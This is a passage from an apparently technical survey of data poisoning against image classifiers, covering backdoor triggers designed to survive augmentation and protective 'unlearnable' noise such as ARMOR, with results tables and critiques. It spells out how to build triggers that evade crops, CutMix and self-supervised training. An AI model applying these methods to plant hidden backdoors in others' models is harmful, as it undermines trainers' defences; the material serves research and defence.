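The attack's goal is a more plausible explanation. A targeted poison relies on a sharp local bend in the decision boundary, which MaxUp penalises. A poisoner who wants more errors everywhere can shift the whole boundary slightly, which leaves it just as smooth. The logistic regression result supports this explanation. The model's boundary is always straight, so it has no local bends for MaxUp to remove, yet its accuracy dropped the most.

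The tests also measure success differently, but this probably matters less. A targeted attack either succeeds or fails, so weakening it slightly can turn a success into a failure, whereas a drop in accuracy should shrink gradually as the poisons weaken. If MaxUp had halved the poisons' effect, the convolutional network would have lost about 0.55 points instead of 1.11.

However, the MNIST test may have used a very mild form of MaxUp. Lu and colleagues say only that they added random perturbations to the images. On CIFAR-10, MaxUp with cutout lowered clean accuracy by six points, so it changed what the network learned. On MNIST, no result moved by more than 0.02 points, as would be expected if the perturbations were too small to matter. The experiments also differ in the dataset, the budget and the limits on how much each image can change. Running both attacks on CIFAR-10 against the same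 version of MaxUp would separate these explanations. Lu and colleagues had already shown that their attack lowers ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 89.41%, but they reported MaxUp results only for MNIST.

Adversarial poisoning could in principle also defend against attacks on overall accuracy, because the trainer can put any attack's loss into the formula. The 2021 paper left out these attacks on the grounds that a trainer can notice them before using the model. There is some evidence that training on the right kind of attack helps. Bal et al. (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, applied adversarial training to poisoned labels instead of poisoned images, and their models stayed more accurate than the alternatives they tested as the poisoner was allowed to change more labels.

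## Backdoor triggers built to survive augmentation

CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image over another, greatly weakened simple image backdoors in tests by Borgnia and colleagues, but the poisoner in those tests did not adapt the attack to it. A poisoner who expects a particular augmentation can choose a trigger that survives it. Researchers have built triggers that survive crops, flips and colour changes, and in some experiments augmentation made the backdoor work better.

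### A small patch against mixup and CutMix

Borgnia and colleagues put a random 4×4 patch on CIFAR-10 training images of one class and left the labels correct. After training, they added the patch to test images of another class and measured how often the model assigned them to the first class. They averaged over four runs in 2020 and repeated the test with 20 runs in 2021.

| Share of the class patched | Test | No strong augmentation | Mixup | CutMix |
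| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2020, 4 runs | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 100% | 2021, 20 runs | 98.3% | 99.8% | 14.1% |
| 10% | 2020, 4 runs | 57% | 42% | 23% |
| 10% | 2021, 20 runs | 45.6% | 23.9% | 7.0% |

Mixup gave no protection when the poisoner patched every image in the class, because it fades the patch and the label together. If every dog image has the patch, a blend of 70% dog and 30% cat shows the patch at 70% strength and has the label 0.7 dog. The patch's strength always equals the dog's share of the label, so the model can predict the label from the patch without using the rest of the image. When only a tenth of the dog images had the patch, the model had to learn what dogs look like, and mixup roughly halved the attack's success rate in the larger test.

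CutMix can remove the patch, but it often misses it or covers only part of it. A 16×16 rectangle centred at random on a 32×32 image touches a 4×4 patch in the middle if the rectangle's centre falls within a 20-pixel range in each direction, which has a probability of (20/32)², or about 39%. It covers the whole patch if its centre falls within a 12-pixel range, which has a probability of (12/32)², or about 14%. The rectangles in these tests varied in size, and averaging over the sizes raises the probability of touching the patch to about 65% and of covering it to about 35%. If the patch is in a corner, a 16×16 rectangle touches it only 14% of the time.

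The loss of patches alone probably can't explain the drop from 98% to 14%. Even if CutMix left only a third of the patches intact, the model would still train on more than 1,600 of them in each pass through the data. Without CutMix, 500 patched images were enough for the attack to succeed about half the time.

CutMix's effect on the labels is probably more important. When CutMix pastes part of a patched dog into a picture of a cat, the new label is partly "dog", but the patch comes along only if it lies inside the pasted piece. The model therefore often has to recognise part of a dog without the patch. Borgnia and colleagues give much the same explanation, and their accuracy figures support it. Accuracy on clean images was 94% when they patched a tenth of the class, but fell to 85% when they patched all of it. The drop is about what we would expect if the model misclassified every clean image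 of one class out of ten. CutMix brought accuracy back to 94%, while mixup left it at 85%.

The 2021 paper also tested two more elaborate backdoors, with 20 trials each. CutMix lowered the success rate of a hidden-trigger attack, in which the training images contain no visible trigger, from 60% to 10%, and that of a clean-label attack from 65% to 15%. Mixup lowered them to 20% and 25%. In both papers, however, Borgnia and colleagues adapted only the gradient-matching attack, so the backdoor tests don't show how well CutMix would work against a trigger designed to survive it.

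### Copies in every corner

The simplest way to protect a trigger is to repeat it. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) used a 3×3 pattern in one corner of CIFAR-10 images. They kept the labels correct and made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the pattern, so that the model would rely on it. The attack worked when the trainer used no augmentation, but random crops and flips made it "essentially ineffective".

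Turner and colleagues then put a copy of the trigger in each of the four corners, mirrored so that a flip only swaps the copies. A small shift may cut some of them off, but it moves at least one further into the picture, where it stays whole. With this change, the backdoor's success rate was higher with augmentation than without. They suggest that augmentation makes the images harder to learn, so the model relies more on the trigger, which is easier to learn.

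This attack was fully adaptive, since Turner and colleagues assumed that the poisoner knew the training procedure. It is less clear whether the same method would work against CutMix. A 16×16 rectangle pasted onto a poisoned image can reach only one corner, so at least three copies of the trigger would survive. But a rectangle cut from a poisoned image would carry at most one copy, and often none, so CutMix would still produce many images with part of the poisoned image's label and no trigger.

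### Rehearsing the changes

Another approach is to teach the model to recognise the trigger in many positions. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, began by showing how much position can matter. They trained CIFAR-10 models on images with a 3×3 square in one corner. When they moved the square by two or three pixels in the test images, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%.

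One defence transforms the test image instead of the training data. The user mirrors each image before classifying it, or shrinks it by a few pixels and pads it back to full size at a random position. To beat this defence, the poisoner randomly flips and shrinks the poisoned images before training. The table gives success rates for VGG-19, one of the two networks tested.

| Trigger | Poisoner rehearses | Test image unchanged | Mirrored | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
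| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solid square | no | 100% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Solid square | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint square | no | 100% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Faint square | yes | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Symmetrical trigger, correct labels | no | 95.6% | 95.7% | 3.7% |
| Symmetrical trigger, correct labels | yes | 86.0% | 86.3% | 90.9% |

The last two rows show results for the attack by Turner and colleagues. Its symmetrical trigger, built to survive mirroring, did so without any rehearsal, but shrinking still defeated it.

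Li, Zhai and colleagues worried that the black borders left by shrinking might become a trigger themselves, so when they tested the rehearsed attacks they transformed the clean training images too. The model therefore trained with random flips and shrinking as augmentation, and the backdoor still worked nearly every time. If a trainer augments images that already contain a trigger, the augmentation can show the model the trigger in many positions, just as the poisoner's rehearsal does.

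The two attacks poisoned very different amounts of data, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the failure of the one-corner trigger. For the solid square, Li, Zhai and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the training set and gave those images the wrong label. With so many examples and no other clue to the label, the model could learn the trigger wherever it appeared. The attack with correct labels poisoned only a quarter of one class, and rehearsal lowered its success on unchanged images from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li, Zhai and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of poisons, since a moving trigger takes more examples to learn. Augmentation may therefore raise the number of poisons an attack needs, even when it doesn't stop the attack.

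Preparing a trigger for image changes also has limits. The success rate fell sharply when the user shrank test images by more than the four pixels the poisoner had prepared for. Changes that left the trigger in place had much less effect. Strong random noise on the test images reduced one model's accuracy from about 94% to 36%, but the solid square trigger still worked every time. Its success rate also stayed at 100% under large random changes to contrast, brightness, hue and saturation.

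### A pattern across the whole image

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) distinguishes patch triggers from triggers that cover the entire image. If a whole-image pattern repeats at regular intervals, almost any crop contains several repeats, and the pattern looks much the same after a shift or flip.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) tested such a pattern against much stronger augmentation. In self-supervised learning, the trainer first trains a network without labels, then uses a small labelled dataset to train a classifier on the network's internal representations. The methods attacked in the paper make two randomly changed versions of each image and train the network to represent them similarly. The random changes included crops that kept as little as a fifth of the image, flips,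 colour shifts and conversion to greyscale.

The trigger is a faint, regular ripple in the colours, which the poisoner adds by strengthening a few chosen frequencies. It barely affects brightness, so people are unlikely to notice it. The poisoner adds it to 1% of the training images, all from the class the poisoner wants the model to assign to triggered images. The next table compares this trigger with 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) had used patch triggers earlier. SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam are self-supervised training methods.

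| Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch in a fixed corner | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| Patch at a random position | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| Ripple across the whole image | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |

With ten classes, a success rate of about 10% is no better than chance. The corner patch fails because crops nearly always remove it. For example, a 23×23 crop covers about half of a 32×32 image and can be taken from 100 positions. Only one of these crops contains a whole 5×5 patch in a given corner, but all 100 contain a patch in the middle. A patch at a random position sometimes lands near the middle, which probably explains its intermediate results.

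Li, Pang and colleagues use a simplified model to explain how the ripple becomes linked to a class without any labels. Suppose the network's representation of a poisoned image $x_*$ is a mixture of its representations of the clean image $x$ and the trigger $r$, so that $f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x)+\alpha f(r)$. Write $x^+$ and $r^+$ for the clean image and the trigger as they appear in the second random version. The similarity between the two versions is then

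$$f(x_*)^{\top}f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\top}f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^{\top}f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^{\top}f(r^+)+f(r)^{\top}f(x^+)\big].$$

Training increases this similarity, and it can do so by increasing the terms in square brackets, which compare the trigger with images of the chosen class, so the network learns to represent the two alike. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the bracketed terms carry half the total weight. If a crop removes the trigger from both versions, these terms disappear and the poison has no effect. The trigger can also be too strong. When Li, Pang and colleagues raised its strength in both the training and the test images, the success rate rose to 100% and then fell to zero, because the trigger masked the features of the class.

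The poisoner did not need to know the network or the trainer's exact settings, only that the training would involve changes of this general kind. The results were weaker on harder data. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the ripple succeeded 20% to 39% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for randomly placed patches. The abstract's success rate of at least 99% depends on making the trigger five times as strong in the test images as in the poisons, so the poisoner must be able to alter the test images that much.

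The ripple doesn't survive every change either. Because it affects only colour, converting an image to greyscale removes it. The trainer did this to a fifth of the versions at random, so both versions of an image kept their colour about 64% of the time, which was evidently enough for the attack to work. Adding random noise to the training images had little effect up to a level of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, but at 25 it cut the attack's success rate to 16% and the model's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. That is a good result for the trainer, but the poisoner had not prepared for noise and could have tried a stronger ripple or a lower frequency.

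A good trigger has to remain present after augmentation and also look different from anything augmentation produces. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reports that several invisible triggers designed for ordinary training fail in self-supervised learning because they resemble its augmentations. A network trained to give an image the same representation before and after a slight colour change also learns to ignore a trigger that consists of such a change. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) also uses a trigger that covers the whole image, and reports that it works both in self-supervised learning and in ordinary training with correct labels.

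### Where the trigger sits during training

In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, the poisoner added an L-shaped trigger to CIFAR images and gave them the wrong label. Crops and flips helped the trainer only when combined with a penalty that makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input.

Even the combination was much less effective with longer training. With about 2% of the images poisoned and 90 passes through the data, raising the penalty from the lowest to the highest of three levels cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 7%, and accuracy from 81% to 75%. With 450 passes and the highest penalty, accuracy recovered to 79%, but the success rate rose to 71%. A defence can therefore look strong partly because training stopped before the model had fully learned the trigger. This could also apply to MaxUp and four-way mixup.

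The paper explains why augmentation helps in terms of the trigger's position. It calculates the pattern of pixel changes for which the curvature of the model's loss is greatest. In a strongly poisoned model, this pattern looks like the trigger. It appeared exactly where the poisoner had put the trigger when the model was trained without augmentation, but could appear elsewhere with augmentation, as one would expect if crops and flips move the trigger around during training. Each position then gets fewer examples, so the poisoner needs more poisons to build an equally strong association.

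However, the code in the paper's appendix adds the trigger after the crop and flip, so the trigger is in the same place in every poisoned image. If the experiments used that code, augmentation cannot have helped by moving the trigger. It may have helped by giving the model more varied clean images, but that would not explain why the pattern moved.

The order matters because someone who can only alter the dataset has to add the trigger before the trainer augments the images. In the paper's experiments with augmentation, the poisoner had access to the training process and chose new images to poison on every pass, while its tests of a fixed poisoned dataset did not use augmentation. Li, Zhai and colleagues also cropped images before adding their ordinary trigger, so their model never saw it shifted. That may be why moving the trigger by only two or three pixels weakened the attack so much.

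### Augmentation by generative models

Some trainers enlarge small datasets with images from a generative model. This gives a poisoner another way to attack, because one model can influence thousands of training examples.

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, studied a poisoner who can alter the generated images. Existing invisible triggers worked much less well on these images than on photographs. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to a clean model still recognising the class more easily in generated images with the trigger, since a model that can use ordinary features relies less on the trigger. On one dataset, the clean model's average confidence in the correct class was 0.45 for generated images with the trigger and 0.33 for photographs with it. On a dataset of pets, the averages were 0.30 and 0.29, a difference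 too small to explain much.

Xiang and colleagues instead add the trigger inside the generator. They used the image model Stable Diffusion, which builds a picture from a compressed representation. The poisoner slightly rescales and shifts that representation partway through, and the generator incorporates the change into a natural-looking picture. They report that this improved the success rate by 46.43% on average, with almost no loss of accuracy. The poisoner has to control the generation process, which is a much stronger assumption than being able to add a few files to a public dataset.

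The attack in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2026) needed no such access. The study used point clouds, sets of points in space that represent objects and help self-driving cars recognise their surroundings. The poisoner deleted a random half of the points from some objects of one class and kept the labels correct. The trainer either trained the classifier on these objects directly or used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), then trained the classifier on the GAN's synthetic objects.

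| Share of the class poisoned | Extra misses, original objects | Extra misses, GAN-generated objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

The percentages are averages over five runs. They give the additional missed objects as a share of all 600 test objects, only 300 of which belonged to the poisoned class. At 40% poisoning, the classifier therefore missed about 35 more of those 300 objects after training on the originals and about 106 more after training on the GAN's output. Lazrag and colleagues conclude that augmentation amplified the poison. A crop or flip changes one poisoned example at a time, but a GAN learns from the whole dataset, so damage to some objects can affect everything it generates.

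The results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, which is that a GAN trained on damaged data may just produce poor objects, and a classifier trained on them will recognise fewer real ones. The synthetic objects replaced the originals in the poisoned class, while the other class kept its real objects. Mixing the synthetic objects with clean originals, as trainers often do, might reduce the harm considerably. The poisoner also used random damage instead of a trigger, so the experiment doesn't show whether a GAN would copy a backdoor into its output or smooth it away.

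## Unlearnable images optimised against the trainer's augmentations

To make unlearnable examples, the poisoner adds faint noise to their own photographs before posting them, for instance to keep a company from training a face-recognition model on them. The trainer uses augmentation to learn from the photographs despite the noise. Researchers measure the protection by the trained model's accuracy on clean test images, where lower accuracy means better protection.

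In most of these experiments the poisoner alters every training image, so mixup has no clean images to dilute the poisons. But the trainer has the advantage of moving last and can try one countermeasure after another. The poisoner cannot improve the noise after releasing the images, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of such protections. The survey also found that researchers have tested most protections mainly against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all.

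### Noise that leaves little to learn

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimising noise, which makes the training images too easy. In the notation used earlier, the poisoner solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner minimisation searches for noise $\Delta_i$, within the perturbation bound $\epsilon$, that minimises a surrogate model's loss on the correct label. The outer minimisation trains the surrogate on the perturbed images. The poisoner wants a high loss on clean images after training, but the formula doesn't include that goal. Omitting it makes the problem much easier, because the poisoner doesn't have to calculate how a pixel affects the final weights.

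In practice the poisoner alternates between the two. On CIFAR-10, Huang, Ma and colleagues trained the surrogate for ten steps and then updated the noise on every image 20 times with

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{\epsilon}\Big(\Delta_i-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i)\big)\Big).$$

With a bound of 8, each update moved a pixel by 0.8 in whichever direction lowered the loss. The cycle repeated until the surrogate misclassified fewer than 1% of the protected images.

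The usual training loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Training on an image raises the score of its correct label in proportion to $1-p$. This factor is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so an image at $p = 0.99$ changes the weights about 50 times less than one at $p = 0.5$.

The noise makes images easy to classify because it is easier to learn than their content. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found that the noise from several such methods is almost linearly separable, so a network needs little more than a weighted sum of pixel values to tell which class it belongs to. Recognising a dog from the image content takes a far more complex calculation. Noise built directly from simple, linearly separable patterns works just as well. Once the network can predict the label from the noise, the loss is close to zero, so further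 training teaches it little about dogs. It then does badly on clean test images, which don't have the noise.

ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 95% to 19.93% when each image had its own noise, and to 16.42% when all images of a class shared the same noise. Random guessing would give 10%.

The noise protects the images that carry it but does not make the rest of the dataset less useful. When Huang, Ma and colleagues protected 80% of the images, the model reached 86.85% accuracy, only slightly more than the 84.30% it reached when trained on the clean 20% alone. They also protected the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The trained model recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

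### Preparing for adversarial training

The trainer can fight back with adversarial training, which raised accuracy on the protected CIFAR-10 images to about 85% in the 2021 paper. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, therefore put the trainer's search for the most harmful change inside the poisoner's problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\rho_u}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\rho_a}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

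Here $\delta_i$ is the trainer's change and $\rho_a$ its largest allowed size, called the radius. The noise $\Delta_i$ now has to keep the loss low even after the trainer's worst change. This can only work if the poisoner's bound $\rho_u$ is larger than the radius. Otherwise the trainer is allowed the change $\delta_i = -\Delta_i$, which restores the original image, so the worst-case loss cannot be lower than the loss on the clean image.

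This version turned out to be fragile when the trainer also used standard augmentation. Fu and colleagues fixed it in the same way that Geiping and colleagues had prepared gradient matching for crops and flips, by averaging over random transformations $a$ during the search:

$$\min_{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\rho_u}\;\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\rho_a}\mathcal{L}\big(F(a(x_i+\Delta_i)+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

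The next table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. Every trainer used standard augmentation, and the poisoner's bound was 8. The last two columns give results for noise prepared for a radius of 4.

| Trainer's radius | No noise | Error-minimising noise | Min-min-max noise | Min-min-max noise with random transformations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 18.55% | 27.09% |
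| 2 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 91.76% | 30.69% |
| 4 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 89.41% | 48.16% |

Under adversarial training with a radius of 2, noise optimised over the random transformations gave a great deal of protection, whereas noise optimised without them gave almost none. In ordinary training, the noise optimised without them worked even though the trainer used crops and flips. Augmentation therefore defeated this noise only when combined with adversarial training.

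### What the first augmentation tests found

Crops and flips had also done little to counter the original error-minimising noise. Huang, Ma and colleagues used random shifts, crops, flips and rotations in all their tests, and accuracy still fell below 20%. They then tried four stronger augmentations, including Fast AutoAugment, a learned combination of rotations, cutout, and changes to contrast, brightness and sharpness.

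| Type of noise | Cutout | CutMix | Mixup | Fast AutoAugment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different for each image | 19.30% | 22.40% | 58.51% | 42.70% |
| Same for the whole class | 14.62% | 16.19% | 17.63% | 22.89% |

The main text describes the noise as "fairly robust" to all four augmentations. That description fits cutout and CutMix, but mixup nearly tripled the model's accuracy when each image had its own noise.

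Mixup did not help against noise shared by a whole class, probably because it weakens the noise and the label together, as it did with a backdoor patch on every image of a class. But shared noise is easier for a trainer to discover, because the same pattern recurs in every image of the class.

### Greyscale and JPEG compression

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested 12 kinds of protective noise and found all of them vulnerable to simpler countermeasures, either converting the images to greyscale or saving them as heavily compressed JPEG files. On average, compression restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.73%. Neither countermeasure is random, so they are not strictly augmentations, but a trainer can add them to the same pipeline.

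Greyscale conversion removes noise that consists mainly of colour differences. The standard formula for brightness is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If the noise raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4, brightness changes by only 2.39 − 2.35 = 0.04, so the noise almost disappears. The colour ripple used as a backdoor trigger in self-supervised learning had the same weakness.

JPEG compression removes fine detail. It splits an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Rounding to multiples of 50, for example, erases noise that raises a fine pattern's strength from 0 to 20, because 20 rounds to 0. Heavy compression also erases some useful detail, which lowers accuracy on clean data.

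The better countermeasure depends on the kind of surrogate the poisoner used. The trainer doesn't need to know which kind it was, since they can train one model with each countermeasure and keep the one that does better on a few clean images.

A poisoner can respond by applying the compression while searching for the noise. For greyscale, the poisoner converts each image to grey before computing the loss, so noise in the colours alone no longer lowers it. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* tested poisons adapted to greyscale, to JPEG and to both. The protection from adapted noise was far from reliable at the usual bound of 8, but noise adapted to both countermeasures protected the images much better at a bound of 16.

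The larger bound probably matters because each countermeasure rules out some kinds of noise. Noise has to change brightness to survive greyscale conversion and be fairly coarse to survive JPEG compression. Coarse changes in brightness are among the easiest for people to see, so a poisoner who prepares for both countermeasures may have to visibly damage the photographs.

### How ARMOR prepares for augmentation

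*ARMOR* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to make error-minimising noise withstand strong augmentation. Gong, Wang and colleagues first tested DeepAA, a learned augmentation that stacks several layers of operations such as rotations and colour changes. The operations are chosen so that the training gradient from the changed images points the same way as the gradient from the originals. When models were trained on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise, DeepAA raised accuracy from 25.08% to 56.05% for ResNet-18 and from 21.38% to 66.14% for the larger WideResNet.

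The lower figures are labelled "no augmentation", but the trainer probably used crops and flips, because ResNet-18 reached 94.09% on unprotected images under the same label. Schwarzschild and colleagues got 87% without augmentation and 95% with it.

DeepAA may help because some of its operations change how the noise relates to the label. For example, inverting an image flips the sign of the noise at every pixel, so +8 becomes −8. If the trainer inverts half the images, a weighted sum that identified the dog noise gives the opposite result for those images.

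ARMOR's noise minimises the loss after augmentation:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\Delta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(a(x+\Delta),\theta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The poisoner doesn't know the trainer's network or augmentation, so the method has to choose stand-ins for both.

**The surrogate model.** ARMOR uses ResNet-18 with an extra component, a non-local module, in each of its first two blocks. The early layers of an ordinary image network combine only neighbouring pixels. The module replaces the feature $u_i$ at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

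$$v_i=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}e^{\varphi(u_i)^{\top}\phi(u_j)}\,W u_j,$$

where $\varphi$, $\phi$ and $W$ are linear functions learned in training and $C$ is a normalising factor. Gong, Wang and colleagues reason that augmentation makes networks rely on larger areas of an image, so a surrogate that can do this from the start should benefit more from augmentation and produce better noise.

**The augmentation for each class.** ARMOR picks from a list of 18 operations, one of which leaves the image unchanged. For each class, it draws two batches of protected images, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and chooses the operation $o$ that maximises

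$$\frac{\langle g(X_1),\,g(o(X_2))\rangle}{\lVert g(X_1)\rVert\,\lVert g(o(X_2))\rVert},$$

where $g$ is the average gradient on a second, auxiliary model. This is the cosine from gradient matching, used here to select an augmentation. The poisoner repeats the choice as the noise changes.

**The step size.** Error-minimising noise normally moves every pixel by the same amount at each update. ARMOR instead keeps a running average $n_{i,t}$ of the squared gradient size for each image $i$ and sets the step at update $t$ to

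$$\alpha_t=\frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{\sum_i n_{i,t}}},\qquad n_{i,t}=\beta\, n_{i,t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\rVert_2^2,$$

with constants $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $c$. When the loss is changing steeply the steps are short, which makes it less likely that the search will overshoot. When the gradients are small the steps are longer, up to a maximum of $\gamma/c$.

### Accuracy after adaptation

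The next table compares the accuracy of ResNet-18 on clean test images under error-minimising noise (EM) and ARMOR. PuzzleMix is a version of mixup that chooses which parts of each image to keep, and feature distillation is a modified form of JPEG compression. Mini-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, and VGG-Face here contains photographs of 200 people.

| Trainer's augmentation | CIFAR-10, EM | CIFAR-10, ARMOR | CIFAR-100, EM | CIFAR-100, ARMOR | Mini-ImageNet, EM | Mini-ImageNet, ARMOR | VGG-Face, ARMOR |
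| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "None" | 25.1% | 12.9% | 15.2% | 12.6% | 15.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Mixup | 33.7% | 21.2% | 18.0% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| PuzzleMix | 40.5% | 17.9% | 28.6% | 12.6% | 18.1% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Feature distillation | 31.2% | 16.1% | 22.1% | 21.6% | 21.4% | 11.1% | 0.7% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 44.0% | 22.9% | 32.3% | 17.1% | 18.9% | 13.8% | 3.3% |
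| DeepAA | 56.1% | 28.8% | 39.9% | 25.1% | 58.1% | 11.7% | 23.1% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 30.84% for ARMOR with DeepAA on CIFAR-10 and 22.60% on CIFAR-100, in what appear to be the same tests.)

ARMOR protected better in every comparison, but DeepAA still more than doubled the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 12.9% to 28.8%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with DeepAA was similar across all five networks tested, between 28% and 32%, including 30.73% for WideResNet.

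The abstract's claim that ARMOR lowers accuracy by up to 60% more than earlier methods depends on a comparison with a weak baseline, NTGA. NTGA noise is designed to work on unknown networks, but it let ResNet-18 reach 90.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with DeepAA. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, also found NTGA vulnerable to image transformations and adversarial training. The strongest baseline was usually the noise from Fu and colleagues, which held accuracy to 43.25% on CIFAR-10 and 27.07% on CIFAR-100. ARMOR lowered accuracy by about 14 points more than this noise on CIFAR-10, but by only two points more on CIFAR-100.

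Much of the improvement also seems to have little to do with augmentation. Gong, Wang and colleagues added ARMOR's parts one at a time and tested each version against DeepAA on CIFAR-10.

| Noise | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error-minimising noise | 56.05% | 66.14% |
| With augmentation in the search | 42.24% | 44.07% |
| With the non-local module as well | 41.92% | 43.66% |
| With the step-size rule as well | 28.84% | 30.73% |

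The step-size rule lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 13 points, almost as much as preparing for augmentation did. The non-local module hardly changed accuracy for these two networks, but it lowered VGG-16's by six points. The paper doesn't test ordinary error-minimising noise with the same step-size rule, which would be a fairer comparison.

The error-minimising noise in this comparison may also have been weaker than the original. Gong, Wang and colleagues updated the noise 10 times per cycle and stopped when the surrogate's error fell to 10%, whereas Huang, Ma and colleagues updated it 20 times and stopped at 1% in their 2021 paper. ARMOR used the same shorter search, so a longer one might improve both methods. Still, the older noise held ResNet-18 to 19.93% accuracy in its original test and 25.08% in this one. With mixup, accuracy was instead lower in this test (33.65%) than in 2021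 (58.51%), so it is unclear how much mixup helps the trainer.

### Problems with the face results

Face photographs are the most obvious thing to protect this way, but ARMOR's results on them are its least reliable. Two of the paper's tables report how well four augmentations worked against the older noises on VGG-Face. For mixup against error-minimising noise, the first gives 47.96% and the second 7.96%. All eight shared figures differ by exactly 20, 30 or 40 percentage points. Separate measurements would not differ by such round numbers every time, so at least one table must be wrong. The error matters because the older noises appear to lose much of their effect on faces in the first table but mostly keep it in the second.

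The perturbation bound is also unclear. The description of the experiments gives a bound of 8 for every method, but a later table shows that ARMOR's main result on faces, 23.10% accuracy with DeepAA, used a bound of 16. With a bound of 8, the model reached 70.68%. The older error-minimising noise reduced accuracy to 42.63%, so if that noise had a bound of 8, it protected faces better than ARMOR did at the same bound.

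A separate test is closer to how people would use the method, because only 40 of the 200 people in the dataset had noise added to their photographs. A model trained with DeepAA recognised those 40 people 36% of the time when the noise came from ARMOR and 78% of the time when it was error-minimising noise. It recognised everyone else about 97% of the time. The paper does not give the bound for this test, so the same doubt applies.

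### Whether ARMOR was first, and what it was tested against

Gong, Wang and colleagues say in ARMOR that they were the first to reveal that augmentation weakens unlearnable examples, but earlier papers contain evidence of it. In the 2021 paper that introduced error-minimising noise, mixup had already raised accuracy to 58.51%. Fu and colleagues reported in 2022 that standard augmentation broke an early version of their noise, and *Image Shortcut Squeezing* followed in 2023. ARMOR also cites the 2021 paper *Going Grayscale*. Its contribution is a new way of preparing for augmentation, with tests on several learned methods.

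Its main test was fairly favourable to the poisoner, because the trainer's DeepAA chose from the same 18 operations that ARMOR used to make the noise, and both methods selected operations by comparing gradients. The poisoner knew the general family of augmentations but not the trainer's exact choice.

ARMOR's search did not include Mixup, PuzzleMix or feature distillation, so they test whether its protection extends to other augmentations. It held CIFAR-10 accuracy to between 16% and 21% against all three, which is good evidence that it does. The feature distillation result doesn't tell us much about how ARMOR would do against ordinary JPEG, however. Feature distillation raised accuracy on the older error-minimising noise only from 25% to 31%, so it was a much weaker countermeasure than the compression in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*.

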